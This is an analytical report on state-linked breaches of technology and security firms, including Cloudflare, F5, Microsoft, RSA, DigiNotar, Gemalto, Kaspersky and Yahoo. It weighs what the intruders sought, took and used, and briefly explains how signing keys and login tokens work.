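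The intruder searched Cloudflare's internal wiki for terms such as "remote access", "secret" and "token". They opened 202 of its 194,100 pages, and 36 of about two million entries in the bug-tracking system. Some of these entries dealt with unfixed flaws and ways around two-step login, and some with Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. The intruder also viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and packed 76 into archives on a Cloudflare server. The code was probably stolen, but Cloudflare couldn't establish whether the archives had left its network, so it acted as though they had.

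Almost all of the 76 repositories concerned backups, the configuration of Cloudflare's worldwide network, identity, remote access, and the tools the company uses to set up its servers. A few contained encrypted passwords and keys. The intruder chose code that shows how to get around inside the network, rather than the code that makes the service fast or filters out attacks, which a competitor would presumably have wanted. The intruder also tried and failed to reach a server with access to a new data centre in São Paulo.

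Cloudflare concluded that a "nation state" wanted lasting and widespread access to its network. It named no country and published no evidence that a state was responsible. The conclusion about access is much sounder because it follows from the amount and subject matter of the code, whoever the intruder was.

### F5: code, flaws and customers' settings together

F5, a Seattle company, sells BIG-IP, a line of equipment and software that sits between the internet and an organisation's applications. BIG-IP spreads traffic across servers and can control who logs in. F5's customers include 85 per cent of the Fortune 500, according to *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (Claims Journal, 2025). Unit 42's *Threat Brief* reported more than 600,000 machines behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet.

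F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October, after the US Justice Department had decided a delay was warranted. F5 said in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the American stock-market regulator, that the intruders had long-term access to the systems where it develops BIG-IP and where its engineers share knowledge. They copied files containing portions of the BIG-IP code and information about flaws F5 was still working on. Some of the files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems.

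Anyone planning to break into F5's customers could use these files together to look for new flaws in the code, start exploiting the known ones at once, and see from the settings which customers were exposed. A rival would also have wanted the code, but would have had little use for notes on bugs that F5 was about to fix, so the intruders were probably seeking access to customers. However, F5 kept the code and the notes on engineering systems that the intruders had already entered, and they may have copied whatever was there.

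F5 found no evidence that the intruders had altered its code or its build pipeline, and outside security firms reviewed that finding. It also found no evidence that they had accessed the systems for NGINX, its widely used web server software, or the company's financial and customer-relations records. F5 did replace its signing certificates and keys on 13 October, two days before the announcement. The Stack quotes Ryan Dewhurst of the security firm watchTowr as saying F5 had not ruled out that the intruders stole the old ones. Replacing keys is a sensible precaution after any deep intrusion and does not show that anyone took them.

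The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive on the day of the announcement. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's warning that the stolen code could give the intruders "a technical advantage" in attacking F5's products. CISA added that they could analyse the code to find zero-days, flaws for which no fix exists yet. Federal agencies had to list their F5 equipment and update the main products by 22 October. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that a senior US official spoke of potentially "catastrophic" compromises. These warnings were about what the intruders might do, and CISA did not claim that they had already done it.

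F5 and CISA both blamed a state without naming it. Unnamed people interviewed by Bloomberg accused China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025). TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack* adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the accusation. Bloomberg's sources also said the intruders used Brickstorm, malware that Mandiant associates with a suspected Chinese group. A law firm's alert, Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 security incident*, repeated an attribution to a particular Chinese espionage group. But in September 2026, SC Media's *F5 patches critical zero-day flaw exploited in BIG-IP APM* still said the culprits had not been publicly identified. China is the best-supported suspect, but outsiders can't check the evidence.

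Bloomberg's sources also said the intruders had entered F5 in 2023 through its own BIG-IP software. If so, they could break into at least one BIG-IP system before they stole any of the code. They had perhaps two years to study the code before F5 noticed them.

### The attacks on BIG-IP in 2026

In October 2025 F5 said that it knew of no undisclosed flaw that would let attackers run commands on BIG-IP, and of no attacks using its undisclosed flaws. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* repeated this, with the qualification that the statement relied on the logs F5 had. Five months later F5 revised its assessment of CVE-2025-53521, a flaw in the part of BIG-IP that controls users' access. When F5 first announced the flaw, on the day it disclosed the breach, it thought attackers could use it only to knock a system out of service. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting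 F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) explains that the flaw could in fact give them control of the machine. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reported on 28 March that attackers were already exploiting it.

The thieves could have known about this flaw early. F5 fixed 44 flaws in October 2025, and BeyondMachines' *F5 Networks reports major nation state breach* says that these included the ones in the stolen files. But other hackers can also find a flaw after it is fixed, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Knowing whether the attacks began before or after the October update would help show whether the attackers learned of this flaw from the stolen notes, but the public warnings give no starting date.

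*Dissecting a PHP web server rootkit*, by the security firm Sophos, describes malicious software from hacked BIG-IP systems. The software plants a hidden control page in the machine's memory and leaves the files on disk unchanged, so a scan of those files would miss it. Help Net Security's *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* (2026) reports that a companion program survives BIG-IP upgrades and that F5 has linked related activity to the re-rated flaw. Whoever wrote the software evidently knew BIG-IP intimately, and might have learned about it from the stolen code or by taking apart a BIG-IP system of their own. CybelAngel's *PoisonedRefresh is the F5 Rootkit Your File Scanner Won’t Find* notes that nobody has publicly named a culprit.

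On 22 September 2026 F5 announced another flaw, and attackers had exploited this one before a fix existed. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes it as a memory overflow in systems that issue login tokens to applications. People find this type of mistake by reading code. The flaw is present in version 17.1.0 of BIG-IP, which F5 had released by 2023, so the intruders may well have had access to the faulty lines. But F5 has said only that they took portions of the code, and neither F5 nor CISA has said who exploited the flaw or against whom.

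Hackers were attacking BIG-IP long before F5's source code was stolen. *Bringing Access Back* (Raggi, Aprahamian and colleagues, 2024) describes a hacker, probably Chinese, who exploited a BIG-IP flaw in October 2023. That flaw was already public, and researchers had found it without F5's code. Resecurity's *F5 BIG-IP Source Code Leak Tied to State-Linked Campaigns Using BRICKSTORM Backdoor* claims that a Chinese group has been targeting BIG-IP users since the breach. Even if that is correct, BIG-IP is an attractive target anyway, so the attacks of 2026 are roughly what one would expect whether or not the thieves were using the code.

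### Earlier attempts to trace stolen flaws

Reuters reported in October 2017, citing five former Microsoft employees, that intruders had broken into the company's database of unfixed flaws early in 2013. The database covered critical flaws in Windows and other widely used products, and little more than a password protected it. Microsoft announced an intrusion in February 2013 but did not mention the database.

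Microsoft's staff compared the flaws in the database with known attacks on other organisations. They found that hackers had used some of these flaws, but concluded that the hackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the former employees thought the study had too little data to support that conclusion. It relied on automatic reports of program crashes, and a well-made exploit often causes no crash. Microsoft fixed the flaws within months, which limited the damage but also made any use of them harder to detect later.

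The culprits belonged to a skilled group that also broke into Apple, Facebook and Twitter around the same time. Researchers have disagreed on whether a government was behind the group, and the security firm Symantec thought it more likely that the group stole corporate secrets for money. The breach shows what a thief can get from a bug database, but it can't count as a state operation.

Symantec's 2012 report *The Elderwood Project* used a different method. It followed the Operation Aurora group through later attacks and counted eight zero-days over about three years, at a time when most groups had none. Symantec reasoned that finding so many would take a great deal of work with only the compiled programs, but much less with the source code. Five of the eight were in Flash, whose maker, Adobe, was a known Aurora victim.

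This is the best circumstantial case that a group turned stolen code into exploits, but it is weak. Adobe had found no evidence of a theft, Flash had many flaws that many other people also found, and the remaining zero-days were in products from Microsoft, which was not a known victim of Aurora. In 2014 Symantec itself suggested that a single supplier might have been providing exploits to several groups, which would explain the large number of zero-days without any stolen code.

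Timing can be misleading, as it was with the Exchange attacks of early 2021. Hackers were exploiting zero-days in Exchange within weeks of Russian intruders looking at its code in late 2020. But Microsoft blamed the first attacks on a Chinese group, and a researcher at the Taiwanese firm DEVCORE had found two of the flaws in December by studying the product as sold.

### Would a copied product stay hidden?

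The table sets out the five main cases by grade.

| Victim | Sought | Reached | Taken | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Activists' mail | Two accounts in part; reportedly a code repository | Unspecified intellectual property; reportedly login code | Not shown |
| Huawei | Military ties; ways into its products | Email archive; code of some products | Customer list and training material; amount of code unknown | Not shown |
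| Microsoft | Passwords and keys | Files in many repositories | Parts of Azure, Intune and Exchange | Not shown |
| Cloudflare | Ways deeper into its network | 120 repositories | Probably 76 repositories | Not shown |
| F5 | Not public | BIG-IP development systems | Part of the code, notes on flaws, some customers' settings | Not shown; unknown attackers exploited BIG-IP in 2026 |

The last column lists no case in which stolen code was copied or used to break in. A sceptic could object that we can learn nothing from this, because a rival that had used stolen code would hide it inside a product whose own code is secret. The absence of known copies would then reflect how well companies conceal them.

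This argument has some merit, but code is easier to trace than a manufacturing process because programmers who copy it tend to copy its mistakes too. When Cisco sued Huawei in 2003 over router software, it alleged that Huawei's version contained the same bugs as its own. An expert who compared the two found that even comments and spacing matched, and Huawei changed the disputed code before the companies settled. There was no finding that a state had hacked Cisco. In the Sinovel case, investigators likewise found the stolen software in working turbines. When a rival sells its product, the victim can take it apart and has good reason to do so.

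The objection also leaves out evidence that does not depend on what happened afterwards. At Microsoft and Cloudflare, the intruders searched for passwords and ways through the network, and left most of the code alone. The NSA wrote down what it wanted from its breach of Huawei. This evidence favours one use over the other even if no exploit or copied product is ever found. The purpose is less certain at Google and F5, because neither company has published search terms and the case for access rests on the kind of material the intruders chose.

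The objection is strongest for online services. Their code runs on the owner's machines and customers never receive it, so a victim can't examine a suspected copy. Rewritten code, like a redrawn design, also would not match the original. If a company learned from Google's login system in 2010 how to build a better one, outsiders would probably still not know.

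## Why do intruders take signing keys and attack identity systems?

A signing key lets an intruder impersonate a company or one of its users, though it is no use for building a rival product. In most known cases, the intruders wanted to reach someone other than the company that held the keys, such as a defence contractor, Gmail users in Iran or American diplomats. The clearest exception is a Chinese group that stole keys from video game companies and also stole from the games themselves.

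### How a computer checks a signature

Suppose Anna logs in to her employer's mail. The identity system checks her password and gives her browser a login token, a short signed text such as "this is Anna, valid until 6 pm". The mail server never receives the password. It checks the token's signature and opens Anna's mailbox.

The check relies on two related numbers, a private key that only the identity system holds and a public key that anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3, and both work with the number 33. The identity system first uses a fixed rule to turn the text into a number, say 4. It raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The mail server raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. It also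 applies the fixed rule to the text and accepts the token because the result matches that remainder. If someone had changed "Anna" to "Boris", the text would have produced a different number and the check would have failed.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, so an intruder has to steal it or take over the machine that uses it. The intruder can then write "this is Boris" and sign it, and the mail server will accept it. Changing Boris's password doesn't help, because the intruder never needed it. Two-step login doesn't help either, because it takes place before the identity system issues a token. The forgeries work until the company stops accepting the key.

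Companies sign their programs in the same way, and Windows shows the signer's name as the publisher. Computers rely on certificate authorities to determine which public key belongs to which company. These firms sign small files called certificates, each of which links a public key to the name of a company or website. Certificates are public, so a "stolen certificate" means that someone has stolen the matching private key.

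### RSA and the attempt on Lockheed Martin

The security company RSA sold a login device called SecurID. *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (Ladkin, 2021) describes it as a fob that shows a six-digit number, which changes about every 60 seconds. The fob calculates the number from the time and a secret starting value, called the seed. The customer's login server does the same calculation with the same seed and compares the results. Anyone else who has the seed can also calculate the number.

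In March 2011 RSA told its customers that intruders had taken information about SecurID. It said it was confident that this would not allow "a successful direct attack" on them, but warned that the information could help in a broader attack. This was accurate in that an intruder with the seeds would normally still need a user's name and PIN, and would need to know which fob the user carried. But the intruder could trick the user into revealing these.

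The broader attack came within weeks. On 2 June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen data in an attempt on Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Lockheed said it had stopped the attack, though SC Magazine's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reports that some experts doubted it had disclosed everything. Lockheed also replaced 45,000 fobs, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee that October, RSA's chairman, Coviello (2011), said he knew of only one organisation where the stolen information had played a part in an attack.

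RSA did not tell the public exactly what it had lost. The best official description is in the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts. The board wrote that the intruders took the secret keys that generate SecurID codes, at a time when tens of millions of people used SecurID fobs.

The attribution to China is plausible but not very precise. A 2021 Wired article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach*, blames the Chinese military. Google told the board that the RSA theft was linked to the group behind Operation Aurora, which had reportedly taken the code of Google's own login system. Neither account includes evidence that outsiders can check. The choice of Lockheed as a target at least suggests that the intruders wanted military secrets.

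### Mimecast's certificate and Microsoft's key

Mimecast filters and backs up other companies' email. In January 2021 it announced that intruders had obtained a certificate that about a tenth of its customers used to connect Mimecast to their Microsoft 365 accounts. Mimecast said the intruders had used the certificate against only a handful of these customers, but did not name them or say what the intruders had read in their accounts. It tied the breach to the SolarWinds campaign, which had also reached Microsoft's source code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later penalised Mimecast for playing down other parts of the breach.

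A key that Microsoft created in 2016 gave intruders much wider access. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft listed valid consumer and business keys in one place and had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart, so Exchange Online, its mail service for companies and governments, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, whoever held the key could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

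The intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used the key on very few accounts. In May and June 2023 they opened mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The board judged that the group had ties to the Chinese government and was spying. The victims fit that judgement, as they included the US commerce secretary, the American ambassador to Beijing, and staff preparing the secretary of state's visit there. The key might also have opened other Microsoft services, but after studying its logs, Microsoft was confident that the intruders had accessed only email. It thought they had limited themselves to reduce the risk of discovery.

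Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June and almost immediately saw the intruders send deceptive messages to try to get back into the same mailboxes. This is unusually direct evidence that they wanted the key only as a way into those mailboxes.

Microsoft still did not know how the intruders got the key when the board finished its review in March 2024. It had 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Its best lead was an intrusion by the same group in 2021. The group had taken over the computer of an engineer at a company that Microsoft later bought. Microsoft then gave the engineer access to its own network, which let the intruders in too. They looked for documents about identity systems, but Microsoft found no trace of the key in what they reached, and it later corrected a blog post that had suggested otherwise. It also could not rule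 out that they had taken other keys.

Storm-0558 may have been interested in signing keys for a long time. Google told the board that the Aurora intruders had tried to find out which engineers wrote companies' login code and where companies kept the keys for login cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to those intruders, but that link does not show that the same people carried out both operations.

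### False certificates for Gmail

In June and July 2011, intruders gained full control of the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used them to sign certificates for websites that had not asked for any. They ran a script on DigiNotar's own machines, so they may not have needed to copy the keys.

Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm that DigiNotar brought in, counted 531 false certificates. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011) lists certificates for names such as Google, Skype, Facebook, WordPress and Tor, a service that hides what its users look at. Another 25 were for the CIA's website. The intruders had deleted some logs, so there may have been more false certificates.

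Someone who can redirect a victim's internet traffic can use a false certificate to pose as Gmail, decrypt whatever the victim sends and pass it on to the real Gmail so that nothing seems wrong. They can also copy the victim's login cookie and use it to read all the mail already in the account.

Someone evidently did this on a large scale. Browsers often ask the certificate authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar had logs of these requests. Requests about one false Google certificate rose quickly from 4 August 2011, and the certificate stayed in use until DigiNotar cancelled it on 29 August. The requests came from around 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran. Most of the others that Fox-IT sampled were relays, which Iranians may have been using to get around censorship. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency,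 ENISA, treats this as about 300,000 Iranian users. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of users, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. The logs also don't show whose mail was read. Still, Prins had good grounds to conclude that the aim was to intercept private communications in Iran.

The evidence of state involvement is weaker for the break-in than for the use of the certificates. A hacker claimed the break-in as revenge on the Dutch government for the Srebrenica massacre, according to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*. The script on DigiNotar's server contained a slogan also found in a break-in at Comodo, another certificate authority, a few months earlier. One person could perhaps have carried out both break-ins, but redirecting Gmail traffic for so many people in Iran would be very difficult without help from internet providers. ITPro's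 *Iranians the target of DigiNotar hack?* reports the Fox-IT figures as the most solid evidence at the time that the Iranian government or internet providers may have used the certificates.

DigiNotar itself did not survive. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and it went bankrupt in September.

### Malware signed with a game company's name

In September 2020 US prosecutors unsealed charges against five Chinese men whom they linked to a group called APT41. They accused members of the group of breaking into more than a hundred companies and stealing code-signing certificates, many from video game makers. The group used these certificates to sign its own malware, so that a victim's computer would show the program as coming from a real company. Some security software is also less likely to flag signed programs.

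The game companies' keys were useful outside the games industry. In 2013 Kaspersky reported that malware signed with such keys had appeared in attacks on Tibetan and Uyghur activists. But prosecutors also accused two of the men of breaking into game companies to make money from the games' virtual currency. Game companies could therefore be targets for profit as well as for their keys, and a stolen key alone can't show whether the thieves were working for the state or for themselves at the time.

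Western agencies have probably used the same method. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, carried signatures made with keys from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility.

### How many SIM keys did GCHQ obtain?

A mobile phone's SIM card holds a secret number, and the phone company has a copy. When the phone connects, the network sends it a random number. The card combines the two numbers to produce a reply that the network checks and a temporary key that encrypts the call. Someone who has the secret number and records the radio signal can work out the same key, which lets them listen to calls without the phone company's help and decrypt old recordings.

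Gemalto, a company based in the Netherlands, made about two billion SIM cards a year for some 450 operators and had to send the operators files of the cards' secret keys. In February 2015 The Intercept (2015) published documents from Edward Snowden showing that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tried to intercept these files in transit. The agencies read the email of employees at Gemalto, other SIM makers and phone operators. In one two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ looked through the email of 130 people and found almost 8,000 keys. In another, six email addresses yielded 85,000. GCHQ's *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial* records that 300,000 keys were found for a single Somali provider.

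GCHQ had also planted malware on several of Gemalto's computers, and wrote on one slide that "we believe we have their entire network". After a six-day investigation, Gemalto (2015) said that the operation "probably happened" but had reached only its office network, where it did not store keys, and could not have led to a massive theft. It also said it had never sold cards to the Somali operator, and pointed out that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one of GCHQ's tables had come from SIM makers.

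Several experts dismissed this investigation in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015), saying that nobody could properly examine such a large network in six days and that skilled intruders might have left no traces. They were right, but Gemalto's figures about the exchanges come from GCHQ's own document, so they don't depend on how thorough the investigation was. GCHQ certainly obtained hundreds of thousands of keys, and The Intercept puts the total for those three months in the millions. A large share probably never passed through Gemalto's computers, and the number that came from Gemalto is unknown.

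The two sides also disagreed about which calls the stolen keys would expose. Gemalto said only those on old 2G networks, because someone with a stolen 3G or 4G key still could not connect to the network. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called this flatly incorrect and said that no encryption withstands the theft of its keys. An eavesdropper can listen without connecting. Newer networks generally combine the key on the SIM card with another secret chosen by the operator, so a thief might need both. An agency already inside phone companies' networks could probably have obtained that secret too.

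The agencies wanted to listen to phone users in particular countries. GCHQ's documents list Pakistani networks as priority targets. Automated collection of keys failed there, and GCHQ guessed that the operators had started sending them more securely.

### Keys with no known use

The Somali keys are a partial exception to this pattern. GCHQ noted that Somali providers were not on its list of interest and that it had "usefully shared" the find with the NSA. No public evidence shows what the NSA did with it. GCHQ seems to have collected these keys because its method happened to find them, and then looked for someone who wanted them.

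Fox-IT found that the intruders at DigiNotar had misused six of the certificate authorities on the company's servers. They had the same control over at least 24 others, some of which issued certificates for the Dutch government. Fox-IT found no proof that they had used any of these, though it couldn't rule it out because two serial numbers remained unexplained. All the servers were on one Windows network, and one weak password gave access to all of them. The intruders may have gained control of the Dutch government's certificate authorities only because they were on the same network as the ones they needed.

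The theft of RSA's seeds is harder to interpret. The intruders took data that could have helped them against a very large number of users, yet Coviello knew of only one attempt to use it. They may have been targeting only Lockheed, or RSA's customers may have replaced their fobs in time. Other attacks may also have succeeded unnoticed, because a correct code looks the same in the records whether it comes from a thief or the owner.

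In the 2023 Microsoft breach, the State Department noticed the forged logins because it had paid for an extra log of who opened which mailbox and had written its own rule to search it. The Commerce Department had not bought that log and learned of its breach a week later from Microsoft, which could not recreate the missing records.

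## Whose email did they read, and why?

State intruders have sought technology companies' own email and, where the companies run mail services, their users' email. They have mostly read users' email to watch particular people, and company email to learn a company's bargaining position or what it knew about the intruders. Either kind can also contain passwords. The best evidence of motive comes from the breaches of Microsoft and Yahoo. At Microsoft, the intruders first looked for information about themselves. In the Yahoo case, US prosecutors described the people whose accounts two Russian intelligence officers chose.

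### What different inboxes contain

Executives email each other about prices, takeovers and negotiations, so their mail is most useful to the other party in a deal, as in the Westinghouse case.

A security team's email shows which break-ins the team is investigating and which malicious files and internet addresses it recognises. Intruders who read it may learn that they have been detected, and can change their tools before the team blocks them. Company lawyers often work on the same investigations because they advise on what to tell regulators and the police. Their email also covers lawsuits, as it did at SolarWorld.

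Users' mail often has nothing to do with the company that stores it. Intruders tried to read activists' Gmail in Operation Aurora, and used a key stolen from Microsoft to read diplomats' mail, because of who the users were.

### What Midnight Blizzard looked for at Microsoft

In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, the Russian foreign intelligence group that had looked through Microsoft's source code three years earlier, guessed the password of an old test account. According to Microsoft, the group then took over a test application with wide permissions and gave itself a role that let it open mailboxes in the company's corporate mail system.

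Microsoft detected Midnight Blizzard's intrusion on 12 January 2024 and announced it a week later. Microsoft (2024) said the group had opened a "very small percentage" of its corporate mailboxes, which belonged to members of the senior leadership team and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. The group had copied some emails and attached documents. Microsoft's investigation indicated that the group was at first looking for information about itself.

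Microsoft did not publish the search terms or say how it concluded that the group was looking for information about itself. That conclusion also makes the theft sound narrower than a hunt for business plans. But the choice of mailboxes supports it. The group could probably have opened many more accounts than it did, and security staff are the most likely to write about a hacking group. Microsoft's leaders had also dealt with the group's earlier break-in, so the group may have read their mail for the same reason.

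The group probably wanted to know which of its tools and servers Microsoft had identified, though this is an inference. Microsoft investigates the group's attacks on other organisations as well as on itself, so its security staff's email could have revealed how much the company knew about the group's operations elsewhere.

### Passwords in the stolen mail

In January Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had reached its source code, but in March Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had recently used information from the stolen mail to get into some code repositories and internal systems, and had tried to get into others. The mail contained several kinds of secrets, including some that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. The group had also increased some of its other activity, such as guessing passwords, as much as tenfold between January and February. Microsoft still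 had no evidence that anyone had broken into the systems it hosts for customers.

The group used passwords it found in the stolen email, but that doesn't prove it opened the mailboxes to look for them. It may have wanted to read about itself and found the passwords afterwards. But it had searched Microsoft's code for passwords in 2020, so it is unlikely to have ignored them in email.

The stolen mail included correspondence between Microsoft and US federal agencies. On 2 April 2024 CISA sent the agencies an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, which it published on 11 April. The directive ordered them to change any passwords or other credentials known or suspected to be in the stolen emails. By 30 April they also had to check their login records for misuse and work out what they had written to the compromised Microsoft accounts. Microsoft agreed to tell the agencies which emails contained credentials.

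CISA (2024) said in its directive that the group was using credentials from the emails to enter, or try to enter, the systems of Microsoft's customers. It did not say that the group had succeeded at any agency, but it said other organisations might also be affected. Even without passwords, such correspondence might show a foreign intelligence service which products an agency used and what problems it had with them.

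### Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Five days after Microsoft's announcement, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and IT services, disclosed that it had lost email too, probably to the same group. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces HPE's notice to the stock-market regulator. HPE had learned of the break-in on 12 December 2023 from someone it did not name. It believed the intruders had been taking data since May 2023 from a small percentage of its mailboxes, which belonged to staff in cybersecurity, sales and marketing, the business divisions and other functions.

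HPE had already learned in June 2023 that the intruders had copied a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. It investigated with outside experts and took steps to remove the intruders, but evidently did not discover that they were also taking email.

HPE did not say what the intruders were looking for. They may have read the cybersecurity mailboxes to learn what HPE had found out about them, as they did at Microsoft. Or they may have been after information about HPE's customers, which the sales staff would have known more about. Microsoft says the group often breaks into service providers to reach the providers' customers. The list of mailboxes fits either motive, and HPE reported no use of the stolen data.

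### Security firms as targets

A security company's main business is knowledge about hackers, which it stores in research files and testing tools as well as in email. Intruders may also break into one to reach its customers, as in the theft of RSA's login seeds. Dark Reading's *Duqu 2.0 Attack On Kaspersky Lab Opens Chilling New Chapter* contrasts that theft with one at Kaspersky, where the intruders wanted the company's research for themselves.

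Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, found the intruders in early spring 2015, when a prototype of one of its products raised an alarm. They had been inside for several months, according to eWeek's *Kaspersky Lab's Own Network Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Kaspersky's *Duqu is back* (2015) says the intruders were especially interested in four technologies, including a secure operating system and a product for detecting skilled intruders. They also wanted to know about the company's current investigations into such groups. They showed no interest in the sales, marketing, communications or legal departments.

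Kaspersky reported that intruders stole intellectual property, but it did not list what they copied and said none of the information was critical to its products, so the public knows much more about what the intruders sought than about what they took. An intruder could use knowledge of how Kaspersky detects malware to write malware that it would miss, and could read its investigations to learn which operations it was about to expose. A rival antivirus company would have wanted some of the same files, but had no obvious reason to care about the investigations.

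Kaspersky said a state was behind the breach of its network but did not say which. It linked the malware to Duqu, an earlier spying program, and also found it at venues for talks between Iran and six world powers on Iran's nuclear programme. In October 2017 the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had been inside Kaspersky's network, where it saw Russian government hackers using the company's software to search for American secrets. If so, the Israelis may also have wanted to know whom Kaspersky was working with, though they could have discovered the Russian operation by accident. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy.

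At FireEye, the American security firm that had counted Chinese break-ins around the 2015 agreement, the intruders mainly looked for information about certain government customers, according to a December 2020 statement by its chief executive, Kevin Mandia (Fortune, 2020). He said he had seen no evidence that they copied data from the main systems where FireEye kept customer information. A security firm's files on a government agency may describe the agency's weaknesses and the intruders it has already caught.

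The intruders took the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences by imitating an attack. FireEye (2020) said these ranged from simple scripts to large programs for controlling hacked computers. Many were already public, and none used a zero-day. FireEye did not expect the theft to help the intruders much, but it published hundreds of ways to detect or block the tools. It had not seen anyone use the stolen tools. The intruders may have wanted them because hackers who attack with another organisation's tools are harder to identify, but FireEye did not claim to know the motive.

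In testimony to Congress, FireEye said the intruders had pursued particular information and people "as if following collection requirements", the lists that tell spies what to find out. FireEye had treated this focus as one sign that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, so using FireEye's attribution alone to confirm what the intruders were after would be circular. But the US government had its own sources when it blamed Russia for the SolarWinds campaign, through which the intruders had entered FireEye.

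Even the target is uncertain in the case of SentinelOne, another American security firm. In October 2024 it noticed someone checking which of its internet-facing servers were available. Early in 2025 it found intruders at the supplier that handled computer equipment for its employees. SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke* attributes both incidents with high confidence to groups linked to China and says that neither led to a breach of SentinelOne.

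The company thought the checks were probably preparation for a later attack. It could not tell whether the intruders at the supplier were after SentinelOne or only the supplier. The same malware appeared at more than 70 organisations in manufacturing, finance, government and other fields, so the supplier may have been just one of many targets.

SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* argues that security firms attract intruders because breaking into one can reveal how thousands of customers protect themselves. It reports more than 1,000 job applications linked to North Korean IT workers, some for jobs on SentinelOne's intelligence team. The argument is plausible, and Kaspersky's account supports it, but nobody reached anything at SentinelOne that would show what they were after.

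### How Yahoo's users were chosen

In March 2017 US prosecutors charged four people with hacking Yahoo: two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, and two hackers who allegedly worked for them (US Department of Justice, *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*).

According to prosecutors, one of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, copied at least part of Yahoo's user database in November and December 2014. The database contained names, phone numbers and recovery email addresses, along with data needed to forge login cookies for more than 500 million accounts. He also stole Yahoo's source code for making the cookies and got into the tool its staff used to manage accounts. The conspirators could then look up a person's account, forge a cookie for it and open it without a password.

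They opened at least 6,500 accounts this way, about one for every 77,000 in the stolen data. The recovery addresses also showed which other email services the targets used. When a target had an account at Gmail or another service, the officers paid the second hacker, Karim Baratov, to break into it. They gave him more than 80 accounts to attack, and prosecutors counted at least 18 victims at services other than Yahoo.

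Many of the targets were people an intelligence service would want to watch, such as Russian journalists, American and Russian officials, and staff of a Russian cybersecurity company. Others worked for internet companies that the conspirators wanted to break into, so their personal mail was a possible route to their employers' networks. Prosecutors also listed employees of a French transport company, a US airline, a Swiss bitcoin business, and several financial firms in Russia and America, but did not explain why the officers wanted these accounts. The officers may have been following money, gathering economic intelligence, or acting for private reasons.

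One target raises doubt about whether the FSB had approved the whole operation. In April 2016 Dokuchaev allegedly forged a cookie for the account of a senior employee at a Russian webmail company. The FSB can usually demand data from Russian companies, so an officer on official business might not have needed to hack the account. The blog emptywheel says this somewhat supports the theory that the operation was unofficial, but concedes that the FSB might not have wanted to ask the company.

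Belan had aims of his own, if the charges are right. He searched users' mail for credit card and gift card numbers, and he earned commissions by redirecting some of Yahoo's search traffic. According to the US Department of Justice indictment, this scheme involved searches for erectile dysfunction drugs. He also gained access to more than 30 million accounts to supply spammers with the account holders' contacts. An investigator who judged the intrusion by the number of accounts would therefore have concluded that it was a spam operation.

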